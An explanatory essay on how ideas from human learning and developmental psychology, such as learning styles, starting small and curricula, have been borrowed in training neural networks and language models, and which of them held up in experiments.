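# Theories of Human Learning in the Training of AI: Which Borrowed Ideas Held Up and Which Misled

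## What it means to borrow a theory of learning

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program acquires a skill from examples, or from trial and error, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote by hand. From early on, its researchers have taken ideas from education and from developmental psychology, the study of how children's minds grow. A typical example is the ordering of lessons. A teacher puts subtraction before long division because pupils can't do long division without it. An engineer can similarly score training examples for difficulty and start training a network on the easiest ones. Engineers call this ordering a curriculum. They took the word from schools, along with the expectation that ordering helps a network for the same reason it helps a pupil. That expectation may be right, but a network learns very differently from a pupil in a classroom,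 and one needs to know how it learns to see where the expectation could fail.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of them. The weights start out random, and *The New Associationism* (2026), a paper on what AI suggests about human learning, points out that a network in that state can do nothing useful. Training is the process of changing the weights.

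For each example, the network produces an output, and a formula called the loss turns the gap between that output and the right one into a single number. A language model's task is to predict the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the word that really came next. If it gave that word a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; if it gave 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which tells the training software, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The software moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

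$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ its gradient, and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Training overshoots if the steps are too long and wastes computing time if they are too short.

In practice, the software shuffles the data, then averages the gradient over a batch of examples before each step. A random batch roughly represents the whole dataset, so a step that helps with the batch will probably help with the rest. Sorting the data instead loses this benefit. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Common optimizers keep running averages of past gradients and adjust the step for each weight separately. Engineers also usually lower the learning rate during the run, so later examples move the weights less than earlier ones, whereas a human pupil's capacity to change doesn't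 decline on a schedule.

Large language models are trained in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, usually trillions of words of it. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. Many models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, say in mathematics or programming, an automatic check accepts or rejects the answer, and the software changes the weights to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely. The stages differ enough that an idea from education could easily suit one and be useless in another.

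### Three conditions

Evidence about human learners usually comes as an effect size, which is the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. In one trial in the training of health professionals, learners who used study materials in their preferred "learning style" beat a control group on a later test, with a P value of 0.004, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. *The Learning Styles Neuromyth Is Still Thriving in Medical Education* calculates an effect size of 0.06 from the trial's data, which is less than one point on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points. The low P value is a reason to think the gap was real, but it does not show whether the gap was large enough to matter.

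A theory borrowed from education works as claimed in AI training only if it meets three conditions. It must be true of people (the source claim). Some part of machine training must correspond to the part of human learning the theory describes (the mapping). And the trained model must change in the way the theory predicts (the target effect).

The theory of learning styles is weak even as an account of human learning. It holds that people learn better when teaching matches their preferred mode, with "visual" learners doing best with pictures and "auditory" learners with speech. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024), in *Is it really a neuromyth?*, pooled 21 studies with 1,712 participants and found an average benefit of 0.31 from matching, with a wide margin of error (0.05 to 0.57). This average doesn't establish the theory, because visual learners would also gain from pictures if pictures helped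 everyone. For the theory to hold, each group must do better with its own material, but only 26% of the outcome measures showed a benefit for at least two styles.

Engineers borrowed the theory of learning styles anyway. *Leveraging Different Learning Styles for Improved Knowledge Distillation in Biomedical Imaging* (2022) applies it to distillation, in which a large "teacher" network trains smaller "student" networks. The students receive different forms of the teacher's knowledge and also learn from one another, and they did better on medical images than students trained by conventional distillation. The gain may well be real, but it is hardly evidence for learning styles. A likelier explanation is that networks trained in different ways can improve each other. A method can therefore work even if the theory behind it is wrong, which matters to anyone who wants to use the theory to choose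 the next method.

*Can Large Models Teach Student Models to Solve Mathematical Problems* (2025) borrows a plausible account of how students learn, but the way it maps that account onto model training is doubtful. The paper divides human learning into acquiring knowledge and then practising with exercises. It objects that the usual way of distilling mathematical reasoning goes straight to the exercises, which "deviates from the way humans learn", so it has the teacher model write out the general knowledge behind each problem. But a student model has already been pretrained on a vast amount of text. That could equally count as acquiring knowledge, in which case the usual method already follows the human order. The added material might still help, but only a comparison of trained models can show whether it does.

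Sometimes a borrowed idea doesn't improve a model even though the source claim and the mapping both seem sound. Teachers do begin with simple material, and text does reach a network in some order, but Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, reports that in earlier experiments, sorting children's language input by age or simplicity failed to improve language models.

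### How the learners differ

Most failures of mapping come from a few differences between a person and a network. The most striking is how many examples each learns from. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report of a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) estimates that children receive 10 million to 100 million words in early childhood, while many current models are trained on 1 trillion to 10 trillion, at least ten thousand times as many.

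Frank's study also suggests that children get better at learning words as they grow, in a way that language models don't during training. Frank used parents' reports on the vocabulary of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, in English, Norwegian and Japanese, to fit a model in which the odds that a child says a given word grow as $t^{\kappa}$, where $t$ is the child's age. If $\kappa$ were 1, a child would learn equally well from each hour of listening, and doubling the age would double the odds. The estimates ran from 10.6 to 13.3, and even at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. Frank then trained GPT-2 networks, an older design, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly as much as a three-year-old has heard, and estimated the same exponent for individual words at around 1. Frank notes that the evidence is parents' reports and the fit of a model, without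 any experiment on the cause. If the finding is right, a theory about how to time a child's lessons may depend on a growth in learning ability that ordinary pretraining lacks.

Memory differs too. A pupil can recall a past lesson as an event and go back over it. A network keeps only the changes that the lesson made to its weights, and later training on something else can undo them, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. But an engineer can store every old example and present it again unchanged.

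Human learners also differ from networks in fatigue and motivation. Much advice to teachers is about keeping pupils willing to continue, and starting with easy work helps partly by sparing beginners discouragement. A network has no morale to protect in that sense, and a training run stopped overnight resumes in the morning from the same weights. *Less is More* (2025), which compares natural and artificial intelligence from a developmental angle, treats infants' intrinsic motivation, their own drive to explore and learn, as something artificial agents could use too. That may be true, but someone would have to build it, and until then theories that work through boredom or confidence don't apply to networks.

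Children also come prepared to learn from teachers. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, cite the psychologist Michael Tomasello's view that reading intentions, cooperating and learning from one's culture are what distinguish human thinking. A child with these abilities can take a pointing finger as a hint about what matters, whereas a network in pretraining gets a text and a loss. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) makes a related point about language: prediction is clearly not the only signal that human learners have, and the signals children get from interaction could explain some of the gap in efficiency. A language model may pick up some responsiveness to teaching from text in which people teach one another, but it has to learn this from the data, while evolution gives a child a head start.

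Controlled tests of a learning theory are much easier to run on networks than on pupils, because a school can't teach the same child to read twice from the same starting point. An engineer can copy an untrained network and train each copy by a different method. Frank did something of this kind by training a series of networks on larger and larger samples of the same speech, and *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* trains separate models on the recorded surroundings of different children. Engineers therefore have less excuse for justifying a training method only by analogy with human learning.

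None of this rules out borrowing. *The New Associationism* grants that the differences are real and bases its case on the modest point that people and machines face recognisably similar tasks, such as using language, playing chess and recognising new objects. Similar tasks might call for similar methods, which is a fair reason to try a borrowed idea but doesn't show that it will work.

### What comes with the name

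The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked why anyone should try to program an adult mind when one could program a child's and educate it. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The problem then had two parts, the child program and its education. He did not expect to get the program right at once, so the experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another, using judgement to work faster than natural selection. He also assumed, as a first approximation, that the education would take about as much work as a human child's. Measured in words, that guess was far too low for today's language models. The idea of educating a child machine has lasted, and *Formal Raising* (2026) traces current proposals to "raise" AI models back to it.

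Turing was fairly careful with the words he borrowed. He defined a reward as a signal that made the events just before it more likely to recur, and a punishment as one that made them less likely. He added that these definitions presuppose no feelings in the machine. He also saw where the comparison with school would fail. A pupil taught only by rewards and punishments can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given, so a teacher needs some other channel, such as language. He admitted that he had taught one such machine a few things, but by methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

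A quarter of a century later the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that his colleagues had grown careless. He describes a programmer who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND", in a passage that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell (2021) quotes at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. A label that reminds programmers what a piece of code is for is a mnemonic, and McDermott called this one wishful because it assumes what the programmer has yet to show. He suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding. The same test works on training methods. If an engineer announces that networks do better under "ordering G0034", everyone will ask which other orderings the engineer tried, a question that is easier to forget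 when the ordering is called a "curriculum".

Mitchell extends the complaint to the word "learning" itself. We expect a person who has learned something to be able to use it in new settings, and Mitchell observed in 2021 that machine-learning systems often could not. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) describe the same habit as suggestive definition. Researchers coin a technical term that has an everyday meaning, and so bring in connotations they haven't argued for. Their examples include methods named "curiosity" and "fear". They write that once such a term has a technical sense, later papers will confuse readers whether they keep the term or replace it.

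A study of a "reading comprehension" test based on news articles found that a reader could answer 73% of the questions from a single sentence, while only 2% required several. Researchers had also credited a series of improvements in language modelling to new network designs, but a later comparison attributed them to better tuning of settings such as the learning rate. A method named after a classroom practice can easily get undue credit in the same way if its inventors tune it more carefully than the method they compare it with.

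Lipton and Steinhardt think this language can point to a fruitful source of ideas when authors qualify it properly, so they don't want to banish it. Their example is dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Its inventors speculated at length about a likeness to sexual reproduction, but they did so in a section headed "Motivation", where readers were unlikely to mistake it for evidence.

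How common is human-like wording? Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, counted it with a measure called AnthroScore. The software finds a sentence about a "system", "network" or "model", hides that word, and has a language model estimate which pronoun would fit the gap:

$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

A score above zero means that a human pronoun fits better. Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic (treating a machine like a person) if at least one sentence scored above zero. Among 158,847 computer-science abstracts from 2023 and 2024, the anthropomorphic share rose from 34% to 40%. Among those that mention large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In an older collection of papers on language technology, it rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022.

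The trend is clear enough, though the levels deserve some caution. One sentence is a low bar, and an abstract that mentions its model often has more chances to clear it. A count of wording also can't show that the wording misled anyone. Ibrahim and Cheng are more interested in the assumptions behind it, and they pick out five:

- Human-like approaches are the best ones for training models.
- To be safe and helpful, models should explicitly reason about human values and put them into practice.
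- Tests should measure what models can do in human-like ways.
- When a model's behaviour looks human, we should judge it, or read intentions into it, as we would with a person.
- Conversations between people and models mirror conversations between people.

Every borrowing from education depends on the assumption about training, and Ibrahim and Cheng offer some evidence against it. Engineers usually cut text into words and parts of words before giving it to a model, which seems natural to a human reader. Models that work from raw bytes instead have shown promise on misspellings and on languages that the usual method handles badly. Models can also do some of their intermediate work on a problem in internal numbers, without writing out steps in a human language.

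But they concede that thinking of models in human terms has often been useful. They credit it with advances including fine-tuning models to follow instructions and prompting them to work through a problem step by step. They want researchers to keep such ideas and also look for others.

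## Starting small: training networks on language the way children meet it

Children have weaker memories than adults, yet people who begin a language in early childhood usually end up speaking it better than people who begin later. In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that the weaker memory is part of the reason, an idea she called "less is more". It became an early argument for starting networks on simple language.

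The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman describes the mistakes that Newport set out to explain in *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993). Late learners tend to use whole forms as fixed units, without separating their grammatical parts, and often use them where they don't fit. Young native learners who make a similar number of errors more often leave parts out, which suggests that they are taking words apart. Newport proposes that an adult who remembers a long utterance has too many ways to match its parts to parts of its meaning. If any group of word parts could go with any group of meanings, three of each allow 49 pairings and six of each allow 3,969. A child who remembers only a few parts has far fewer pairings to consider.

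The advantage of an early start is hard to attribute to memory, because children differ from adults in so many other ways. Alan Kersten and Julie Earles reported in 2001 that adults learned an invented language better if they first met it in small pieces, but other experiments with invented languages found no benefit. Lai and Poletiek (2013) studied sentences with clauses nested in the middle and found that starting small worked best when simple examples also outnumbered complex ones. These experiments mostly presented the language in stages without manipulating the learner's memory, so they test Newport's idea only indirectly. The original claim about people is therefore plausible but unsettled.

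### Elman's two experiments

Elman used a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time. Each word switches on one input unit, and the signal passes through a hidden layer of 70 units to the output layer, which predicts the next word. The software then copies the hidden layer's activity and feeds it back in with the next word. This copy is the network's only memory of the sentence so far.

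The language had 10 nouns, 12 verbs, the word "who" and a marker for the end of a sentence. Verbs had to agree with their subjects, some verbs needed an object while others could not take one, and relative clauses could nest inside each other. One of Elman's examples is "dogs see boys who cats who mary feeds chase". To predict the last word, a network has to retain the information that "cats" still needs a plural verb while it processes "who mary feeds". The input codes for the words were arbitrary, so the network had to learn which words were nouns and which were plural.

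Training on the full language failed. The network sometimes matched a distant subject and verb correctly and then got a neighbouring pair wrong, as in "the girl chase". Elman tried several network designs, starting weights and learning settings, with the same result.

He then ran two experiments that made the task easier at first. In one, he started with simpler sentences. In the other, he used the full language throughout but wiped the network's memory every few words, and lengthened the interval as training went on.

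| Phase | Staged input: simple and complex sentences | Growing memory: words between wipes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 and 0 | 3–4 |
| 2 | 7,500 and 2,500 | 4–5 |
| 3 | 5,000 and 5,000 | 5–6 |
| 4 | 2,500 and 7,500 | 6–7 |
| 5 | 0 and 10,000 | No wipes |

Each phase consisted of five passes through the sentences, except the one with the shortest memory, which needed 12. A sentence can usually continue in several ways, so Elman compared the network's predictions with how often each possible word actually came next. With staged input, the average cosine between the two (a measure of similarity for which 1 is perfect) was 0.852, and the network also handled new sentences. Growing the memory worked equally well.

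The memory experiment matters more for the comparison with children. Elman pointed out that staged input is a poor model of childhood, because children change as they grow but hear all kinds of adult sentences from the beginning. A short memory has much the same effect as simple sentences, since a network that forgets everything after four words can learn only patterns that fit within four words.

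Elman's explanation of why this should help starts from how the weights change. In his notation, the change in the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \, \delta_i \, a_j, \qquad \delta_i = f'(\text{net}_i) \times \text{error}_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $a_j$ is the activity of the sending unit, and the formula for $\delta_i$ applies to an output unit. The term $f'$ is the slope of an S-shaped curve that turns a unit's total input into an activity between 0 and 1. The slope is 0.25 when the activity is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when the activity is 0.99. A unit close to either extreme therefore hardly changes, even if it is badly wrong. Units start near the middle and move outwards as the network learns, so early lessons have more influence than later ones. If those lessons are simple, the network can settle the difference between nouns and verbs, or singular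 and plural, before long sentences obscure it.

The same reasoning implies that starting small can be disastrous. Elman's example is a function called exclusive-or, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network trained at first without the case where both inputs are 1 will usually learn plain "or", and then can't correct itself when that case is added. Elman's theory therefore supports starting with easy examples when they teach distinctions that remain valid later.

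### The same experiment with different settings

In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (1997), Rohde and Plaut tried to replicate Elman's finding with a more English-like language and got the opposite result. They kept the basic grammar and network but added rules of meaning. For example, anyone could walk, but only a human could walk something else, and only a dog could be walked. They made six versions of the language. One had no rules of meaning, much like Elman's. In the other five, the rules always applied within a clause, and applied between a clause and the one nested in it 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the time.

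Networks on the full-language schedule made 26 passes through a corpus in which 75% of the sentences were complex. Networks on the simple-first schedule made five passes through each of three easier corpora and then 11 through that same corpus. Rohde and Plaut ran each combination of language and schedule 20 times and compared the best 16 runs of each. The full-language networks did better overall, and the simple-first networks did not do better in any of the six languages.

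The simple-first networks had less practice on complex sentences, with about 120,000 presentations against 195,000 for the networks trained on the full language from the start, which might make the comparison seem unfair. But Rohde and Plaut had added six passes to the end of Elman's schedule so that the simple-first networks could finish improving. Elman had also claimed that a network could not master the full language from the start, yet the networks trained that way learned most of it. Their predictions were nearly perfect for sentences with up to one relative clause and quite good with two, though considerably worse with three or four.

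The starting weights may explain why Rohde and Plaut's networks succeeded where Elman's had failed. Elman drew his at random from between −0.001 and 0.001, while Rohde and Plaut used a range of −1 to 1. With weights as small as Elman's, every hidden unit begins with an activity of almost exactly 0.5 whatever the sentence, so the copied memory contains almost no information. The error signal also shrinks as it passes back through those tiny weights. Elman saw an advantage in starting near zero because the activation curve is steepest there, but the steep slope doesn't help much when so little of the signal gets through.

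Rohde and Plaut then reran the experiment with settings close to Elman's, and the networks learned far worse than with Rohde and Plaut's own settings. The average squared error was 0.088 for the full language and 0.107 for simple-first, compared with 0.0042 before. The rerun changed the learning rate, the error measure and two other features of training as well as the starting weights, so the weights were not necessarily to blame. It also didn't reproduce the advantage Elman found for staged input, so part of the disagreement remains unexplained.

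Rohde and Plaut did find one case in which starting small helped. They removed every connection between a main clause and the clauses nested in it, even agreement in number, and used only complex sentences. Networks that started with simple sentences then had an error of 0.064, against 0.105 for the others. In such a language, the words between a subject and its verb give a network no reason to keep the subject in memory. Ordinary language gives it many reasons. In "The dog that chases cats barks," for example, "chases" is already a clue to what kind of subject "barks" has. Rohde and Plaut argue that recurrent networks learn these short-range patterns first even without simplified input, and gradually extend them to longer ones. Simplified input can even do harm, because the network builds representations that it must later rebuild.

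The 1997 experiments didn't test a growing memory directly. *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (Rohde and Plaut, 1999) reports that limited memory was also unnecessary, and that both restrictions hindered learning as the language became more like English. The paper also addresses the older question of how children learn what is ungrammatical when adults seldom correct their grammar. A learner that keeps predicting the next word gets a kind of correction from every failed prediction. *Learnability, stochastic input, and connectionist networks* (Rohde, 2004) adds that if a structure doesn't appear for long enough, the learner can reasonably treat it as either ungrammatical or too rare to matter. This inference works better when the input is unfiltered, because a teacher who filters it may be saving the missing structure for later.

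Elman's result nevertheless became part of the standard case for curricula. The 2009 paper that established curriculum learning as a topic in machine learning traced the idea back to him, although it acknowledged that Rohde and Plaut had seriously questioned his conclusions. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) still cites Elman alongside the 2009 paper when it introduces the method, but doesn't cite Rohde and Plaut. The citation is fair as a history of the idea, but a reader who took it as evidence would be relying on a finding that did not hold when the settings changed.

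### Child-sized corpora

The work described so far used languages of about two dozen words. The BabyLM Challenge offers a test on real English. Since 2023, its teams have trained models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Most of the models are transformers, the design behind current chatbots. A transformer can use all the text in its input directly, instead of relying on one running memory. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* reports that about 56% of the first round's corpus was transcribed or scripted speech, and that about 40% came from sources meant or suitable for children.

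Thirteen of the 31 teams tried a curriculum. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) lists the criteria teams in the challenge have used to order their training data: sentence length, the complexity of sentences or documents, the variety of words, and the presumed difficulty of whole sources. The organisers concluded that the first round's attempts were largely unsuccessful, though some brought modest gains. One team systematically compared a range of strategies and found few improvements over models trained without a curriculum.

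Other changes helped much more. The winner of both main tracks used an improved network design and reached an overall score of 0.74 with 100 million words. The organisers' best baseline scored 0.60, and Llama 2, a much larger model trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 0.71. The winner of a third track, which allowed extra data other than text, kept examples from the same source together but reshuffled the sources on each pass. Its success suggests that order can matter, but its method did not involve putting easy material first.

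Edman and Fraser (2025), in *Mask and You Shall Receive*, wrote that curricula had brought only minimal success in the first two rounds. Their own entry was for masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words. They adjusted which words were hidden according to how well the model could already predict them, rather than sorting the texts, and scores on language-understanding tasks rose substantially. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that this system won the 10-million-word track for language tasks in 2025. If this counts as a curriculum, it is based on the model's current ability and has little to do with the order in which children meet language.

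The clearest recent gain from starting small comes from a model trained on Chinese. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a leading entry that limited training sequences to a length of 32, then 64, then 128, before moving to the full text. It averaged 60.99 on language-understanding tasks, compared with 59.70 for an otherwise comparable model without the schedule. The schedule is fairly close to Elman's growing memory, since a model that sees only short sequences can't learn long-range patterns yet. But the gain was only 1.3 points, whereas Elman reported the difference between success and failure. The main competition also added languages in 2026. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) invited entries trained on English, Dutch and Chinese.

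### Sorting 300 billion tokens

BabyLM models usually go through their small corpus several times, and the 2025 rules allowed ten passes. "Early" and "late" therefore mean less, because by the second pass the model has already seen everything. Large models typically see most of their text once, and Elgaar and Amiri tested the effect of order under that condition. They trained models of 14 million to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens, using the same 2,048-token samples each time and changing only their order. One order was random. The others sorted the samples, from low to high, by the age at which people typically learn the words, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs. Training a model with 1 billion weights on all four orders was too expensive, so they compared only random order and verb variety at that size.

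The sorted orders made training steadier in small models. Elgaar and Amiri measured this partly with the gradient noise scale,

$$\mathcal{B} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{\lVert G \rVert^2}$$

in which $G$ is the true average gradient and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the gradients that individual batches produce. A high value means that batches disagree about which way the weights should move. Random order gave higher values in models of 14 million to 70 million weights. Random-order models of up to 160 million weights also showed signs late in training that the output layer was degenerating, and their loss began to rise again. The sorted orders largely prevented this.

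These benefits shrank as the models grew. By 410 million weights the differences had mostly disappeared, and the trend continued at 1 billion. The smallest model was also trained for an extremely long time, on about 21,000 tokens per weight, compared with 300 for the largest. After 10 billion to 60 billion tokens, the different data orders still gave much the same results. So the finding applies mainly to tiny models that run out of capacity, and it gives little reason to sort the data for a large one.

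Sorting the training text changed accuracy on only some of the grammar tests. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average on questions such as "what did she see?", where the object has moved to the front. The smallest models gained the most, and there was no gain at 410 million weights. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy by about 14 points on phrases such as "at most". Sorting by age of acquisition, the order closest to a child's, did not consistently raise or lower accuracy on the grammar tests.

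Elgaar and Amiri also trained a small model on texts ordered from high to low verb variety, the reverse of the original order. This is a valuable control because the reversed order groups similar texts together just as much as the original does. The reversed run lost much of the gain in accuracy, so direction mattered. But its output layer ended up in much better condition than under random order, which suggests that part of the benefit came from grouping similar texts, regardless of direction.

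The early training material also bore little resemblance to the language children first hear. Samples with low scores often contained computer code, structured data and specialist vocabulary, and some of the highest-scoring samples were little more than lists of words. Sorting by frequency put much of the material from GitHub, a site for sharing code, near the beginning, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages towards the end. As Elgaar and Amiri acknowledge, the experiment therefore can't separate the effect of easy language from the effect of the order of the sources. Reversing the order doesn't solve this, because it reverses the order of the sources too. Separating the two effects would require sorting samples within each source and keeping the mixture of sources constant throughout training.

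### Speech to children as training data

The order of the training data may matter less than its content. Adults often speak to children in short, repetitive sentences, and if this speech makes language easier to learn, a network might benefit from training on it.

*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes an early result in which BabyBERTa, a model with 5 million weights trained on 5 million words of speech to children, matched a standard model on a grammar test. The standard model had 125 million weights and was trained on 30 billion words, 6,000 times as many. But the test used a deliberately limited vocabulary, and the models differed in size and amount of training text as well as in the kind of text. The result showed that a small model can learn a good deal of grammar from speech to children, but not that it would have learned less from the same amount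 of other text.

The advantage disappeared in later comparisons that held more things equal. In one from 2024, models trained only on speech to children did slightly worse on the same grammar test than similar models trained on Wikipedia or a mixed corpus, and far worse on judging similarity of meaning. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) extended the comparison to English, French and German, and the models trained on Wikipedia did better in most cases. In another comparison, models learned grammar better from Project Gutenberg's free e-books than from speech to children, although those trained on speech to children did moderately better on some tests of individual words.

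If such speech helps at all, it may therefore be with vocabulary. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) tests this for verb meanings. Its design avoids BabyBERTa's problem by cutting three other corpora to 15 million tokens, the size of the child-directed one, and training models on both original and altered versions of each.

It is uncertain how closely this training data matches what children experience. The BabyLM organisers note that the amount of speech addressed to children varies by a factor of ten or more across cultures and social groups. Transcribed speech to children made up about 5% of their corpus in the first round and roughly 30% later. Transcripts also leave out the tone of voice, the objects around the child and the adult's response to what the child just did.

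### Critical periods

Newport's proposal was partly meant to explain the critical period, the stage of childhood after which people seldom learn a language to a native standard. Elman suggested that learning itself might produce a similar effect, because a network's units become harder to change as they move towards their extremes. If so, a language model should have trouble learning a second language introduced late in training.

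Ionut Constantinescu and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training models on pairs of languages and varying when the second one began. Starting late did not put the models at a disadvantage in the second language. But they tended to lose the first language once training on it stopped, whereas an adult who moves abroad normally keeps a native language. To get something like a human critical period, the researchers had to add a penalty partway through training that made the existing weights harder to change.

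The result counts against the idea that statistical learning inevitably produces a critical period, and it is compatible with a biological cause in people. It also removes one reason to copy the timing of children's language learning when training a model. A model can still learn a language well when it is introduced late, and the more pressing problem is to keep the model practising the earlier one.

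## Curricula: ordering examples from easy to hard

A curriculum needn't copy the order in which children meet language, or involve language at all. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, describe a curriculum by three parts. The difficulty score ranks the examples. The pacing function, $g(t)$, sets how many of the ranked examples are available at step $t$. The order can be easy first, hard first (an "anti-curriculum") or random. Training then goes as follows:

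1. Score all $N$ examples and sort them in the chosen order.
2. At step $t$, take the first $g(t)$ examples on the list.
3. Draw a batch at random from these and update the weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the run ends.

A linear pacing function, for example, is

$$g(t) = N \min\left(1,\; b + (1-b)\,\frac{t}{aT}\right)$$

where $T$ is the length of the run, $b$ is the share of the data available at the start, and $a$ is the share of the run that passes before all the data is available. With 50,000 images, $b = 0.2$ and $a = 0.8$, the network starts with 10,000 images, has 30,000 after 40% of the run and has all of them after 80%.

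A random-order control makes a fair test possible. A network that starts on the easiest fifth of the data has easier examples than usual and also fewer of them, so it repeats each one more often. If it beats a network trained in the ordinary way, either difference could be the reason. The random-order control uses the same pacing function but adds examples regardless of difficulty, so it also starts with fewer examples, but they are no easier than usual.

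A difficulty score also contains less information than a school curriculum. School lessons build on one another, as long division builds on subtraction. A score might put a sharp photograph of a lorry before a blurred one of a cat, though learning to recognise the lorry does not prepare a network to recognise the cat. The analogy with schooling is therefore weaker than the word "curriculum" suggests, unless the easy examples teach something that the hard ones require.

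### The experiments of 2009

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) named the method in *Curriculum Learning*. They started from the claim that people and animals learn much better when examples come in a meaningful order. They supported it by noting that human education is highly organised and that animal trainers use "shaping", which builds up a behaviour in small steps. They mostly took the claim for granted, though they acknowledged that people disagree about what order to teach concepts in.

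They proposed two ways in which a curriculum might help a network. It might learn faster, because it wastes less time on noisy examples or on ones it isn't ready for. It might also end up with better weights. The loss of a deep network is like a landscape with many valleys, and training can get stuck in a poor one. Mathematicians deal with such problems by a continuation method: they find the lowest point of a smoothed landscape, then gradually restore the detail while following that point. Bengio and colleagues suggested that easy examples play the part of the smoothed landscape. In their notation, if $P(z)$ is how often example $z$ occurs in the full data, the curriculum trains on

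$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z)$$

where $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1 during training. No example's weight $W_\lambda(z)$ ever falls, and all of them reach 1 at the end. The variety of the data, measured by its entropy, must increase throughout.

Their simplest experiment tested the choice of examples, not their order. A linear classifier trained on 50 points had an error rate of 17.1% on new data, compared with 16.3% when it trained only on the points that weren't misleading. In another experiment, a single-layer network called a perceptron trained on 200 artificial examples in which some inputs were irrelevant. The perceptron made fewer errors when the examples with the fewest active irrelevant inputs came first. This was a clean test of order, averaged over 500 repetitions, but the network was about the smallest possible.

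The shape experiment was closer to practical use. A network with three hidden layers had to classify small images as rectangles, ellipses or triangles. It trained first on easy shapes (squares, circles and equilateral triangles), then on the full range. It did best when it spent 128 of at most 256 passes on the easy shapes. This network had seen more distinct images than the baseline, which trained only on the full range, so Bengio and colleagues also trained a network on both sets mixed together. That network still did significantly worse than the one with the best curriculum. They had chosen the learning rate and network size to suit the baseline, which makes the result more convincing.

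The last experiment used 631 million five-word windows from Wikipedia. On its first pass, the curriculum network skipped every window that contained a word outside the 5,000 most common, which left 270 million. The vocabulary then grew by 5,000 words per pass, up to 20,000. Bengio and colleagues measured the average logarithm of the rank that each network gave to the correct last word, where lower is better. The average was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it. If the logarithm is natural, the curriculum improved the rank by about 5%. But the training set grew along with the vocabulary, and the experiment had no control in which it grew by random additions.

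### Twenty-five thousand models

Wu and colleagues included that control when they trained more than 25,000 image classifiers, mostly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs.

Wu and colleagues first asked whether difficulty is a stable property of an image. For each image, they recorded the point in ordinary shuffled training after which the network always classified it correctly. Similar networks learned the images in a similar order, and several difficulty scores agreed closely. They chose the c-score, which is how often a network classifies an example correctly after training only on other examples. The agreement makes the score trustworthy, but it also gives a reason to doubt that sorting will help, because a network trained on shuffled data already learns the easy images first. Rohde and Plaut's networks similarly learned short-range patterns first without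 simplified sentences.

They then tried 180 pacing functions, made from six shapes of curve, six values of $a$ and five of $b$. They ran each one in all three orders, with three random starting points. With that many settings, the best would score about 2.7 standard deviations above the average by chance, even if none of them had any effect. A researcher who compared only that setting with a single ordinary run would wrongly conclude that the curriculum worked.

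Wu and colleagues gave ordinary training as many chances to produce a good result as the curricula had. They made 540 ordinary runs, divided them into 180 groups of three, and used the best group average as a baseline. Many curricula beat the average of all the ordinary runs, but none beat this stricter baseline by a statistically significant margin. The order of examples made no visible difference either. A random order produced the best average on CIFAR-10 and the best single run on CIFAR-100. Any small benefit must therefore have come from the growing dataset.

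There were two exceptions. The standard runs on CIFAR lasted 35,200 steps, or 100 passes through the data. When Wu and colleagues cut training to 1,760 steps, and then to 352, easy-first training beat the other methods, with a larger lead in the shorter runs. At 352 steps the random-order control also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain there came from using fewer images.

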